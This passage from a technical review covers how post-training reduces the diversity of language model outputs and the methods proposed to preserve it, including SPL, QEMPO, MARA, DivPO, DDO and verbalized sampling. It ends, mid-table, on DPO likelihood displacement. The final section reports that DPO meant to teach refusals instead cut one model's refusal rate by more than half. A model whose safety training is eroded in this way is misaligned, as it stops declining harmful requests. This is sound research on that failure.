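Think and Instruct ended at nearly the same level. The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. All models used the same sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness. This temperature was lower than recommended for the base model and reduced the base model's measured variety by about 11%, so it cannot explain a drop this large.

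Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct mainly to the SFT data. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's data came from a wider range of sources. SFT therefore left little diversity in Think for DPO to remove. This explains only part of the difference, because DPO also removed a larger share of the remaining diversity from Instruct (23 of 62 points, or 37%) than from Think (4 of 38, or 11%).

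In the Instruct row, the SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. The Think model's variety had already fallen to 38% of the base level, and training on the Instruct data raised it to 62%, reversing part of the earlier loss. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the Instruct data would have affected the base model directly. The two datasets also differ in more than the number of sources, since the Instruct data leaves out reasoning and adds examples of calling external functions. All the models are from one family and are the same size, so the percentages may not apply to other models.

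The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO lowered diversity by 53 points on one set of news summaries and by 63 on a test of predicting what code does. It lowered diversity far less on open-ended tasks, where the SFT model's diversity was already well below the base model's.

| Instruct, change in points | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
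| Story writing (WritingPrompts) | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Questions about values (PRISM) | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| Varied requests from real users (WildBench) | −61 | −2 | −1 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −39 | +21 | −37 |

Preference training was not the main source of sameness in this model family's stories and answers to questions about values. On GSM8K, DPO increased variety, and reinforcement learning then reversed that increase.

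RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity than it appears. These models answered only 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. They may have kept the base model's variety on tasks like story writing partly because training had changed them so little.

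Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's reasoning before it answers was reducing its variety. When they made the model skip the reasoning, the distance on summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, while the share of summaries judged better than the reference fell from 38% to 13%. This rise in distance does not fit their conclusion that skipping the reasoning did not restore variety on any task. On most other tasks, variety hardly changed or fell, which supports their view that the narrowing is in the trained weights and does not depend on the reasoning format.

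### Better stories that resemble one another

Quality and variety conflicted most in story writing. The base model had a Vendi score of 6.9 on WritingPrompts, its highest on any task, while both finished models scored 2.6. The judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose the finished models' stories over the base model's 97% of the time.

The judge compared stories in pairs, so it could not penalise a story for resembling 15 others by the same model, and the win rate does not measure this similarity. The trained model is better for a reader who wants one good story, but it may not be better for an editor who needs 16 different ones.

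Think's lexical variety score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, much as in the example of the three rivers. The base model's low lexical score may partly reflect repetition within its stories. The contradiction score fell only from about 1.17 to 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct, so stories that were close in theme and tone could still differ in details such as who does what.

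### Removing errors and narrowing correct answers

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes. If a base model gives ten different wrong answers to a sum and the trained model gives only the right one, measured diversity falls even though nothing of value has been lost.

To separate the effect of error removal from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. Dividing the fall in distance among correct answers by the fall among all answers gives the share of the loss that error removal does not explain. The table applies this calculation to their figures for the finished Instruct model.

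| | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Share of loss that persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

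IFEval asks for text that meets a checkable condition, such as a minimum length, and many different texts can meet it. Nearly all of the diversity lost on IFEval was among acceptable answers. On HumanEval, most of the measured loss came from losing programs that didn't work.

Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat different shares in their text: 83% for IFEval, 57 to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The discrepancy is largest for MBPP. The published 38% equals 100% minus 62%, so it may be the share due to removed errors.

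The base model's correct-only distance on HumanEval comes from at most 23 problems, probably the easier ones, because the model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts. Comparing the structure of correct programs leads to a similar conclusion. On a scale where 0 means identical structure, variety on HumanEval was 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 for Think. On MBPP it fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think, so the training did narrow the range of working programs there.

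### Evidence on stages from other models

Earlier research had found that the effect depends on the task. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared SFT with RLHF based on proximal policy optimisation. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that RLHF reduced diversity in summarisation, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, but they found no meaningful difference in instruction following.

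Later studies differ on which stage causes the loss of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite one that found the steepest drop at DPO in story generation and another that attributed a loss of variety in reasoning to SFT. In the Olmo 3 results, models trained with the same recipe lost most of their variety at different stages depending on the data and the task, which could reconcile these findings.

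Another comparison of training stages uses a simpler test, in which a model has to choose at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave models a target distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asked for one choice per call, over 200 calls. They measured the error as total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and observed probabilities. A model that always answers "heads" when asked for a fair coin flip has a distance of 0.5.

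For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the average distance over five targets was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. SFT and DPO contributed about equally to the increase. The distance can also rise without preference training, as it did from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning. Further training does not always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens of ordinary text and code scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

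### Choosing at random

The finished models in this test often repeated the same answer when asked for a random one. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. It gave 7 in 97% of calls when the range was 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. Five other instruction-tuned model families also gave one number disproportionately often on the 1-to-100 task, though it was not the same number for all of them.

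Raising the temperature cannot easily fix this. On some targets, the model's two leading options differed by 14 in log-probability, making the first about 1.2 million times as likely as the second. Flattening this to a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. The same model could state the requested distribution almost exactly when asked to describe it, so it understood the request but failed to make choices that matched it.

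Inventing names is a more natural task than generating random numbers, which a program can supply. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied stories from 20 models in four languages. Without countermeasures, two characters drawn at random from a set of stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if each name had been picked evenly from a list of 14. Elara and Elias were among the most common names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Some repeated choices may therefore come directly from the training examples, whatever the training objective.

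### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching between models often fails to restore variety, because different models give similar answers. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each one from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

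Some of the overlaps were word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help. The best-known example of overlap comes from a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the answers' embeddings, Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups. The larger compared time to a river and the smaller to a weaver.

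Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much this evidence shows. They obtained 2,150 answers to the time prompt from 43 of the models in the original project and labelled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%. The answers were therefore heavily concentrated, as originally reported, but around one dominant idea with a long tail of rare ones, not two clusters. The time prompt was also unusually favourable to the original finding, because time was one of the least varied of 12 topics in a new collection of answers from 15 models.

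Schaeffer and colleagues' stronger objection is that the baseline was too low. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, about 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference, and any two answers on the same topic will exceed it. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Depending on how they identified the ideas, they found that 20 to 32% of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase diversity. That is two to three times the stricter baseline, so the excess is real, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts implied.

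Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might also favour the comparison heavily. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The Hivemind results also cannot show what preference training contributes, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare models before and after each training stage. They mention shared training data and text copied from other models as possible reasons why model families resemble each other, but do not settle the question.

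### Models that are more varied than people

A comparison with human answers can also show that a model is too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures the probability that two independent answers match and divides the model's probability by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers vary more than people's do (over-dispersion).

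Four small instruction-tuned models answered three large opinion surveys, with each model given a demographic group to represent. For three of the models, the median ratio of human variety to model variety was between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers had about a third to two-thirds of the human level of variety. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level before any further training.

The models' Python programs were then compared with programs that people had submitted to a coding site, by structural similarity instead of exact matches. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were less varied than the human programmers, and both Qwen models were more varied. All four models had been instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning does not always leave a model less varied than human programmers.

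Over-dispersion in code is not necessarily a strength, because some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from programs that were wrong in different ways. The human programs had all passed the site's tests, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid Python. The Olmo 3 study separates out the variety among wrong answers by scoring only correct ones.

### When the loss matters

For many requests, similar answers are harmless or even desirable. Everyone who asks whether to mix bleach and vinegar should be told not to, and a user who asks only once doesn't see the other answers the model might have given.

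The loss of diversity matters more when a user makes repeated attempts at a hard problem. Two models might each succeed in 20% of attempts overall. If the first has a 20% chance on every problem, it has a 97% chance of solving any given one within 16 attempts. If the second always solves the same fifth of the problems and always fails on the rest, it still solves only 20% of them after 16 attempts.

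Olmo 3 shows a mild form of this trade-off. Training after SFT made the Instruct model more reliable on algebra problems but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 56% to 71%, while the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83% to 81%. The finished model was still better than the base model, which solved 76% in 16 attempts.

Variety also affects majority voting, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but added only 0.4 points to Think's, which had little room to improve at 93%. A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning, which both had about 49% accuracy on algebra. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared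 with 7 for the other model.

Karouzos and colleagues add that voting can reinforce an error when a model usually answers with a popular misconception. On TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions, voting lowered Think's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%. It also lowered the accuracy of the base model, whose answers are much more varied, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so loss of diversity is not clearly the cause.

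In creative work, the harm is spread over many users. Each may like their story about Elara, and only someone who reads many of the stories will notice the repetition. A user who is brainstorming is affected directly, because a tenth suggestion that restates the first is of little use.

On contested questions, the answers that disappear may be the views of a minority. On PRISM, the effective number of answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6 in both finished Olmo 3 models. Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, with a score of 1.04, while Instruct's score was 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether Think's answers reflected several real viewpoints or were merely inconsistent, and their measures cannot identify which views disappeared.

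Simulated surveys make the loss easier to see, because the human answers are known. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion questions as 100 different personas, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. They repeated a subset 50 times, and 57% of the persona-question pairs in it produced the same answer every time. Each persona stands for many people who disagree among themselves, so its answers should vary even if one real person's might not. The combined answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, so nearly half of the simulated responses would have to change to match them.

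## Training and prompting methods that preserve diversity

Developers can try to keep a model's answers diverse by changing the training objective, the rewards, the training pairs or the prompt. The training methods, tested on models of up to 8 billion parameters, have mostly brought modest gains in diversity, and the best results came with little or no loss of quality. Verbalized sampling, which changes only the prompt, has roughly doubled diversity in creative writing. This result seems to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion from Olmo 3 that changes at inference time (when the finished model is in use) cannot restore lost diversity on their own.

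### A separate weight for randomness

Written out, the KL penalty's two effects are separate terms with the same weight:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β H(π) − β H(π, π_ref).

H(π) is the entropy, the average of −log π(y) over the model's own answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y) over the same answers. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the entropy its own weight, η:

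maximise E[r(y)] + η H(π) − β H(π, π_ref).

The optimal model is then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/η) exp(r(y)/η) = [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)]^(β/η).

The expression in square brackets is the standard optimum, apart from the constant Z. SPL therefore raises the standard probability of each whole answer to the power β/η, as a sampling temperature of η/β would if it applied to whole answers. In the bleach example at β = 0.25, the standard optimum gives the explained answer 93% of the time. Setting η to 1, which is equivalent to a temperature of 4, lowers this to 66%. When raters split 80 to 20 and the reference probabilities are equal, the odds in favour of the majority's answer are about a million to one at η = 0.1, about a thousand to one at η = 0.2, and 4 to 1 at η = 1, which matches the raters' split.

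SPL can also train directly on comparisons, with the loss

SPL loss = −E[log σ(η log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − β log(π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)))].

When η equals β, this is the DPO loss.

An ordinary temperature setting acts on each token separately, so errors accumulate over a long answer. If a higher temperature raises the chance that any given token is garbled from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one garbled token in a 200-token answer rises from 18% to 87%. Token-level temperature can also change which answer is most likely, whereas a temperature applied to whole answers always preserves their order of probability.

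In principle, SPL can cancel typicality bias too. With a biased reward, the exponent on π_ref becomes (α + β)/η, so setting η = α + β brings it back to 1. However, a large η weakens the influence of the reference model. At β = 0.1 and η = 1, if two texts have the same reward but one is a million times less likely under the reference model, it ends up only four times less likely. The reward model then has to recognise almost all bad text by itself. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with η somewhere between β and 1.

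In the chat experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the Anthropic preference data at β = 0.1. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of quality against three measures of diversity. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature in all nine combinations. In six of the nine, it also beat DPO with sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming her Amelia. At a token temperature of 1.4, it produced more variety but also strings of non-words, while SPL at a whole-answer temperature of 2 varied the stories with much less damage to the text. However, a developer has to train a new SPL model for each value of η, whereas anyone running a model can change its token temperature.

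In mathematics, SPL helped only on hard problems when the model was allowed many attempts. On the hardest GSM8K problems, its success rate within 128 attempts was 10% higher than DPO's and 4% higher than DPO's at a raised temperature. SPL needed 84 attempts to match DPO's success rate in 128. On easy and medium problems, standard DPO did best, since concentrating on the most likely solution helps when that solution is usually right.

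SPL also improved calibration on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects. DPO made the model's probabilities for options A to D less well calibrated than before preference training. SPL models with higher whole-answer temperatures were better calibrated than that starting model and answered about as accurately as the DPO model. These answers are only one token long, so an ordinary temperature could have much the same effect, and the case for SPL depends on longer answers.

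### Maximum entropy at a fixed quality

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, propose QEMPO, a method that looks for the most varied model whose average reward is at least as high as that of standard RLHF. The solution is π(y) ∝ exp(λ r(y)), where the constant λ depends on the required reward. This formula doesn't include the reference model, so two answers with equal rewards become equally likely, even if one was much more likely under the reference model. A variant, QEMPO-KL, also limits the distance from the reference model.

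They trained four small open models and had GPT-4o score the models' answers out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions. The diversity score averages measures of variety in vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, diversity | Qwen2.5-7B, quality | Llama-3.1-8B, diversity | Llama-3.1-8B, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.3 | 7.78 | 39.5 | 7.67 |
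| RLHF baseline | 37.0 | 7.90 | 38.0 | 7.80 |
| SPL | 40.8 | 7.82 | 37.2 | 6.71 |
| QEMPO | 38.7 | 7.92 | 39.2 | 7.84 |
| QEMPO-KL | 38.3 | 7.96 | 39.7 | 7.31 |

QEMPO scored higher than the RLHF baseline on all four models, by 1.2 to 2.5 points for diversity and 0.02 to 0.24 points for quality. SPL had the highest diversity of any method on Qwen2.5-7B but the lowest diversity and quality on Llama-3.1-8B. Pan and colleagues attribute this instability to SPL's separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy.

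The formulas don't support that explanation. For training on fixed pairs, the QEMPO loss is the SPL loss with η = 1/λ and β = 0, and the QEMPO-KL loss can be rearranged into the SPL loss with β > 0 and a larger η. In these experiments, QEMPO is equivalent to SPL with η = 0.004 and β = 0, and QEMPO-KL to SPL with η = 0.014 and β = 0.01. The differences between the last three rows must therefore come from the chosen weights or other details of the runs. The optimum doesn't fully explain QEMPO's gain either. At η = 0.004, the optimal model raises the raters' odds to the power 250, compared with 100 for the baseline at β = 0.01, so it would favour majority preferences even more strongly. The models may have stopped far from any optimum, because training lasted only one pass through the data at a low learning rate.

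Pan and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on 12,000 mathematics problems. QEMPO solved about as many problems as RLHF on the first attempt and more when allowed many attempts, especially on harder tests. Training was unstable at first because, when every answer was wrong and earned no reward, the model could still improve its objective by becoming more random, which made its answers worse. Applying the entropy term only to correct answers stabilised training, but this version needs a way to check correctness.

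### Equal probability for every good answer

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, changes the rewards and keeps the rest of the objective. It counts an answer as good if its reward reaches a threshold τ. From the good answers in each training batch, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every good answer with

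r̄(y) = r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

Answers below the threshold keep their rewards. The rarer a good answer is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. With the new reward r̄, π_ref(y) exp(r̄(y)/β) equals π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β) for every good answer y, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum.

Take three answers to the request for a metaphor about time, with β = 0.1 and τ = 0.5:

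| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Standard optimum | MARA reward | MARA optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Time is a thief | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| An unfinished sentence | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 0.20 | 0.0002 |

The river is the anchor and keeps its reward. The thief's reward becomes 0.90 + 0.1 × log(0.60/0.15), or 1.04, which makes up for its lower original reward and lower starting probability. The threshold matters a great deal because if τ were 0.1, the unfinished sentence would count as good and receive a third of the probability. For tasks without a natural threshold, GX-Chen and colleagues count only the highest-scoring answers in each batch as good.

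Many MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often on the task of choosing 1 or 2 at random, where nearly all the standard runs collapsed. The next test gave open-ended requests from real users to Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. One reward model scored answers during training and a different one scored the final test. The comparison method, RLOO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to the one that MARA modified.

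| | Test reward | Variety of wording | Embedding distance | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality, wording and the number of distinct kinds of answer. Each count has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL result is clearly above RLOO's. Embedding distance did not improve and stayed below its level before training.

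One possible reason is that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than of ideas. If the river metaphor has a thousand good wordings and the thief metaphor has only ten, giving each text the same probability still makes 99% of the answers about rivers. MARA also cannot reward an idea that has disappeared from the model's samples.

### Choosing pairs and branches for variety

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), introduced by Jack Lanchantin and colleagues in 2025, keeps the DPO loss but selects different training pairs. The developer samples many answers to a prompt, separates the good ones from the poor ones by score, then picks a rare good answer as the preferred one and a common poor answer as the rejected one. Rarity can be measured by frequency in the sample or by probability under the model. Suppose ten metaphors for time consist of six good ones about a river,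 one good one about a thief and three weak ones about money. Picking the highest score would probably make a river metaphor the preferred answer. DivPO would pair the thief metaphor with one of the weak ones, so training makes the unusual good answer more likely without directly making the river metaphors less likely.

In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted DivPO to agents, which complete tasks through a series of actions, and developed a new method, Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO). To collect data for DDO, they returned to an intermediate point in a successful run and prompted a much larger expert model for alternative actions. They then had the expert continue the run from each alternative to see which ones led to success.

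When one branch succeeds and another fails, DDO uses them as an ordinary DPO pair. When both succeed, it trains towards the square root of the reference model's odds between them, so odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1. This narrows the gap between familiar and unfamiliar successes, whereas typicality bias widens it. In a navigation task, using the square root gave better success and variety than keeping the original odds or making them even.

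The table shows averages over three benchmarks: navigation in a grid world, puzzles with changeable rules, and a simulated online shop. The last column is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts.

| | Success rate | Distinct successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| DivPO, rarity by frequency | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| DivPO, rarity by probability | 0.69 | 0.33 |
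| DPO at temperature 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| DDO | 0.76 | 0.40 |

DDO was the only preference-trained model to beat the SFT model on both measures at the standard temperature of 0.6. The expert's demonstrations alone don't explain this, because DPO used the same branches, and further SFT on only the successful branches produced much lower success rates. The extra strategies were also useful. When Ko and colleagues replaced one action in a successful navigation run, DDO recovered in 75% of cases and DPO in 70%.

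The adapted versions of DivPO made little difference, but this is weak evidence about DivPO's effect on stories or other open-ended text. DDO's main drawback is the data it needs. The expert had 122 billion parameters, compared with 1.7 billion for the model in training. The environment must also allow a return to an earlier state, which is not possible on a website that has already charged a credit card.

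### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt, not the model. The prompt asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and the user or a program then picks from the set. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model still gives the most typical response to each request, so asking for one joke produces the most typical joke, while asking for a distribution of jokes should produce a typical distribution, which can contain many different jokes. Asking only for answers with a stated probability below 10% usually increases variety further.

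Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes with models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. They collected 30 answers per prompt, five at a time. The method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct prompting, measured by embedding distance. The larger GPT and Gemini models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones.

The method's effect on quality depended on the model. On poems, the basic version raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's quality score from 60.6 to 69.7 but lowered GPT-4.1's from 68.6 to 63.7 and Llama's from 48.7 to 41.5. Variants that add step-by-step reasoning or spread the request over several turns often did better.

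Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling comes from asking for several answers at once. When people rated the diversity of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, direct prompting scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, models covered 10% of the possible answers with direct prompting, 64% when asked for a list, and 67% with verbalized sampling.

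The probabilities made a clearer difference when the goal was a realistic distribution. Those that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote for US states were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12, compared with 0.44 for a plain list that names every state once.

Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy on 300 short factual questions. The answer the model gave the highest probability was correct 32.9% of the time on average, compared with 31.0% for direct prompting. The average includes some losses. For one large Qwen model, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 38.1%, and the share of questions with at least one correct answer among five fell from 60.3% to 49.8%.

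The safety check used 353 harmful requests and six models. The refusal rate was 98.2% with direct prompting and 97.5% with verbalized sampling, a difference of about three requests per model. That is smaller than the spread between models, so there is no clear sign that verbalized sampling weakens refusal.

### Whether prompting can undo the loss

Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems generated at each training stage of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter open model. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, the score was about 30% at every stage after the base model, and after DPO it was 66.8% of the base model's score.

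Karouzos and colleagues based their more pessimistic conclusion on the test in which Olmo 3's reasoning models answered without reasoning first. That test supports their warning that switching a reasoning model to direct answers will not generally restore variety. It does not rule out that other changes at inference time could restore it, because it kept the requests and temperature the same.

The two studies also measured different kinds of variety. Karouzos and colleagues compared independent answers to the same prompt, whereas in verbalized sampling the model writes five answers in one response and can make each differ from the earlier ones. Someone who asks for a single joke in the usual way still gets the typical one, so in that sense the collapse remains in the weights. But the Tulu results show that the model can still produce many of the alternatives when the prompt asks for them.

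The results therefore don't conflict, although the claim that inference alone cannot address the loss is broader than the experiment behind it. They also agree that the lasting loss occurs by the end of SFT. Verbalized sampling avoided nearly all of the further drop that DPO caused in Tulu's poems, but it didn't recover the third of the base model's variety that had disappeared by the end of SFT. Most of the variety that Olmo 3's stories lost had also disappeared by that stage.

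Raising the temperature can also increase diversity, at least for agents. In the DDO experiments, raising DPO's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 increased distinct successes per attempt from 0.31 to 0.39. The success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.67, although Ko and colleagues describe the gain as coming at the expense of success. DDO's main advantage was its higher success rate, which DPO did not match at any temperature tested.

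A direct test would apply verbalized sampling to every Olmo 3 checkpoint and, where possible, count variety only among correct answers. That restriction matters because when Zhang and colleagues asked for less and less probable answers to factual questions, the share of correct answers eventually fell.

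## How DPO can make the preferred answer, or a refusal, less likely

Mode collapse makes favoured answers too likely, but DPO can also make a preferred answer less likely than it was before training, even as the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues called this effect "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and showed that it can undo safety training. When they used DPO to train the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

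### The loss depends only on a gap

The DPO loss compares how far training has moved the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. It has no term for any other answer, or for the preferred answer on its own. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, and β is 0.1.

| | Before training | After training | Another result with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
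| Dispreferred answer | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Third answer | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

After training, the preferred answer's log-ratio is log(0.30/0.50), or −0.51, and the dispreferred answer's is log(0.05/0.40), or −2.08. The gap between them is 1.57. Multiplying by β gives 0.157, and −log σ(0.157) is 0.618. The loss has fallen even though the preferred answer has lost two-fifths of its probability, because the dispreferred answer has lost seven-eighths. In the last column, training has worked as intended, but the loss is the same because the preferred answer is again six times as likely as the dispreferred one.

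*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the dispreferred answer's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the preferred answer. Because the loss uses log-probabilities, the same change in probability also counts for more when an answer is unlikely. Raising the preferred answer from 0.50 to 0.60 widens the gap between the two log-probabilities by 0.18, while lowering the dispreferred answer from 0.15 to 0.05 widens it by 1.10.

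DPO can make preferred answers less likely even though the objective behind it includes a KL penalty. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Each of these answers contributes π_ref(y) × t log t to the penalty, where t = π(y)/π_ref(y), and this contribution is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the optimum of this objective gives every answer in the dataset at most 37% of its original probability, including the preferred ones. The DPO loss allows such a solution, but training need not reach it.

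### How similar answers send probability elsewhere

The loss allows displacement, but that doesn't explain why training would produce it. Researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training pairs, or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by using a single prompt per run and single-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After a short SFT stage on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO and averaged the results over ten randomly chosen prompts.

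| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and another form of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes and Yeah, and other forms of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of Yes |
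| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No and Never, and other forms of Sure |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants, such as "Yes" with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Base models without the SFT stage gave similar results.

The explanation lies in how a model computes probabilities. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, h, called the hidden embedding, and every token z has an output vector W(z). The token's score is the inner product ⟨W(z), h⟩. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. For single-token answers, this total cancels out of the gap:

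log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) = ⟨W(y⁺) − W(y⁻), h⟩.

Training widens the gap by moving h in the direction W(y⁺) − W(y⁻). This also changes the score of every other token z, in proportion to ⟨W(z), W(y⁺) − W(y⁻)⟩. The subtraction removes whatever the two output vectors have in common, so if the answers are similar, most of the preferred answer's meaning cancels and the remaining direction can point towards something quite different.

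In an invented example, the output vectors are (1, 0) for Yes, (−1, 1) for No and (−2, 1) for Never, where the first number measures agreement. The No vector minus the Never vector is (1, 0), so training to prefer No over Never increases the first number in h.

| Hidden embedding h | Yes | No | Never | Odds of No over Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4), before training | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.7 to 1 |
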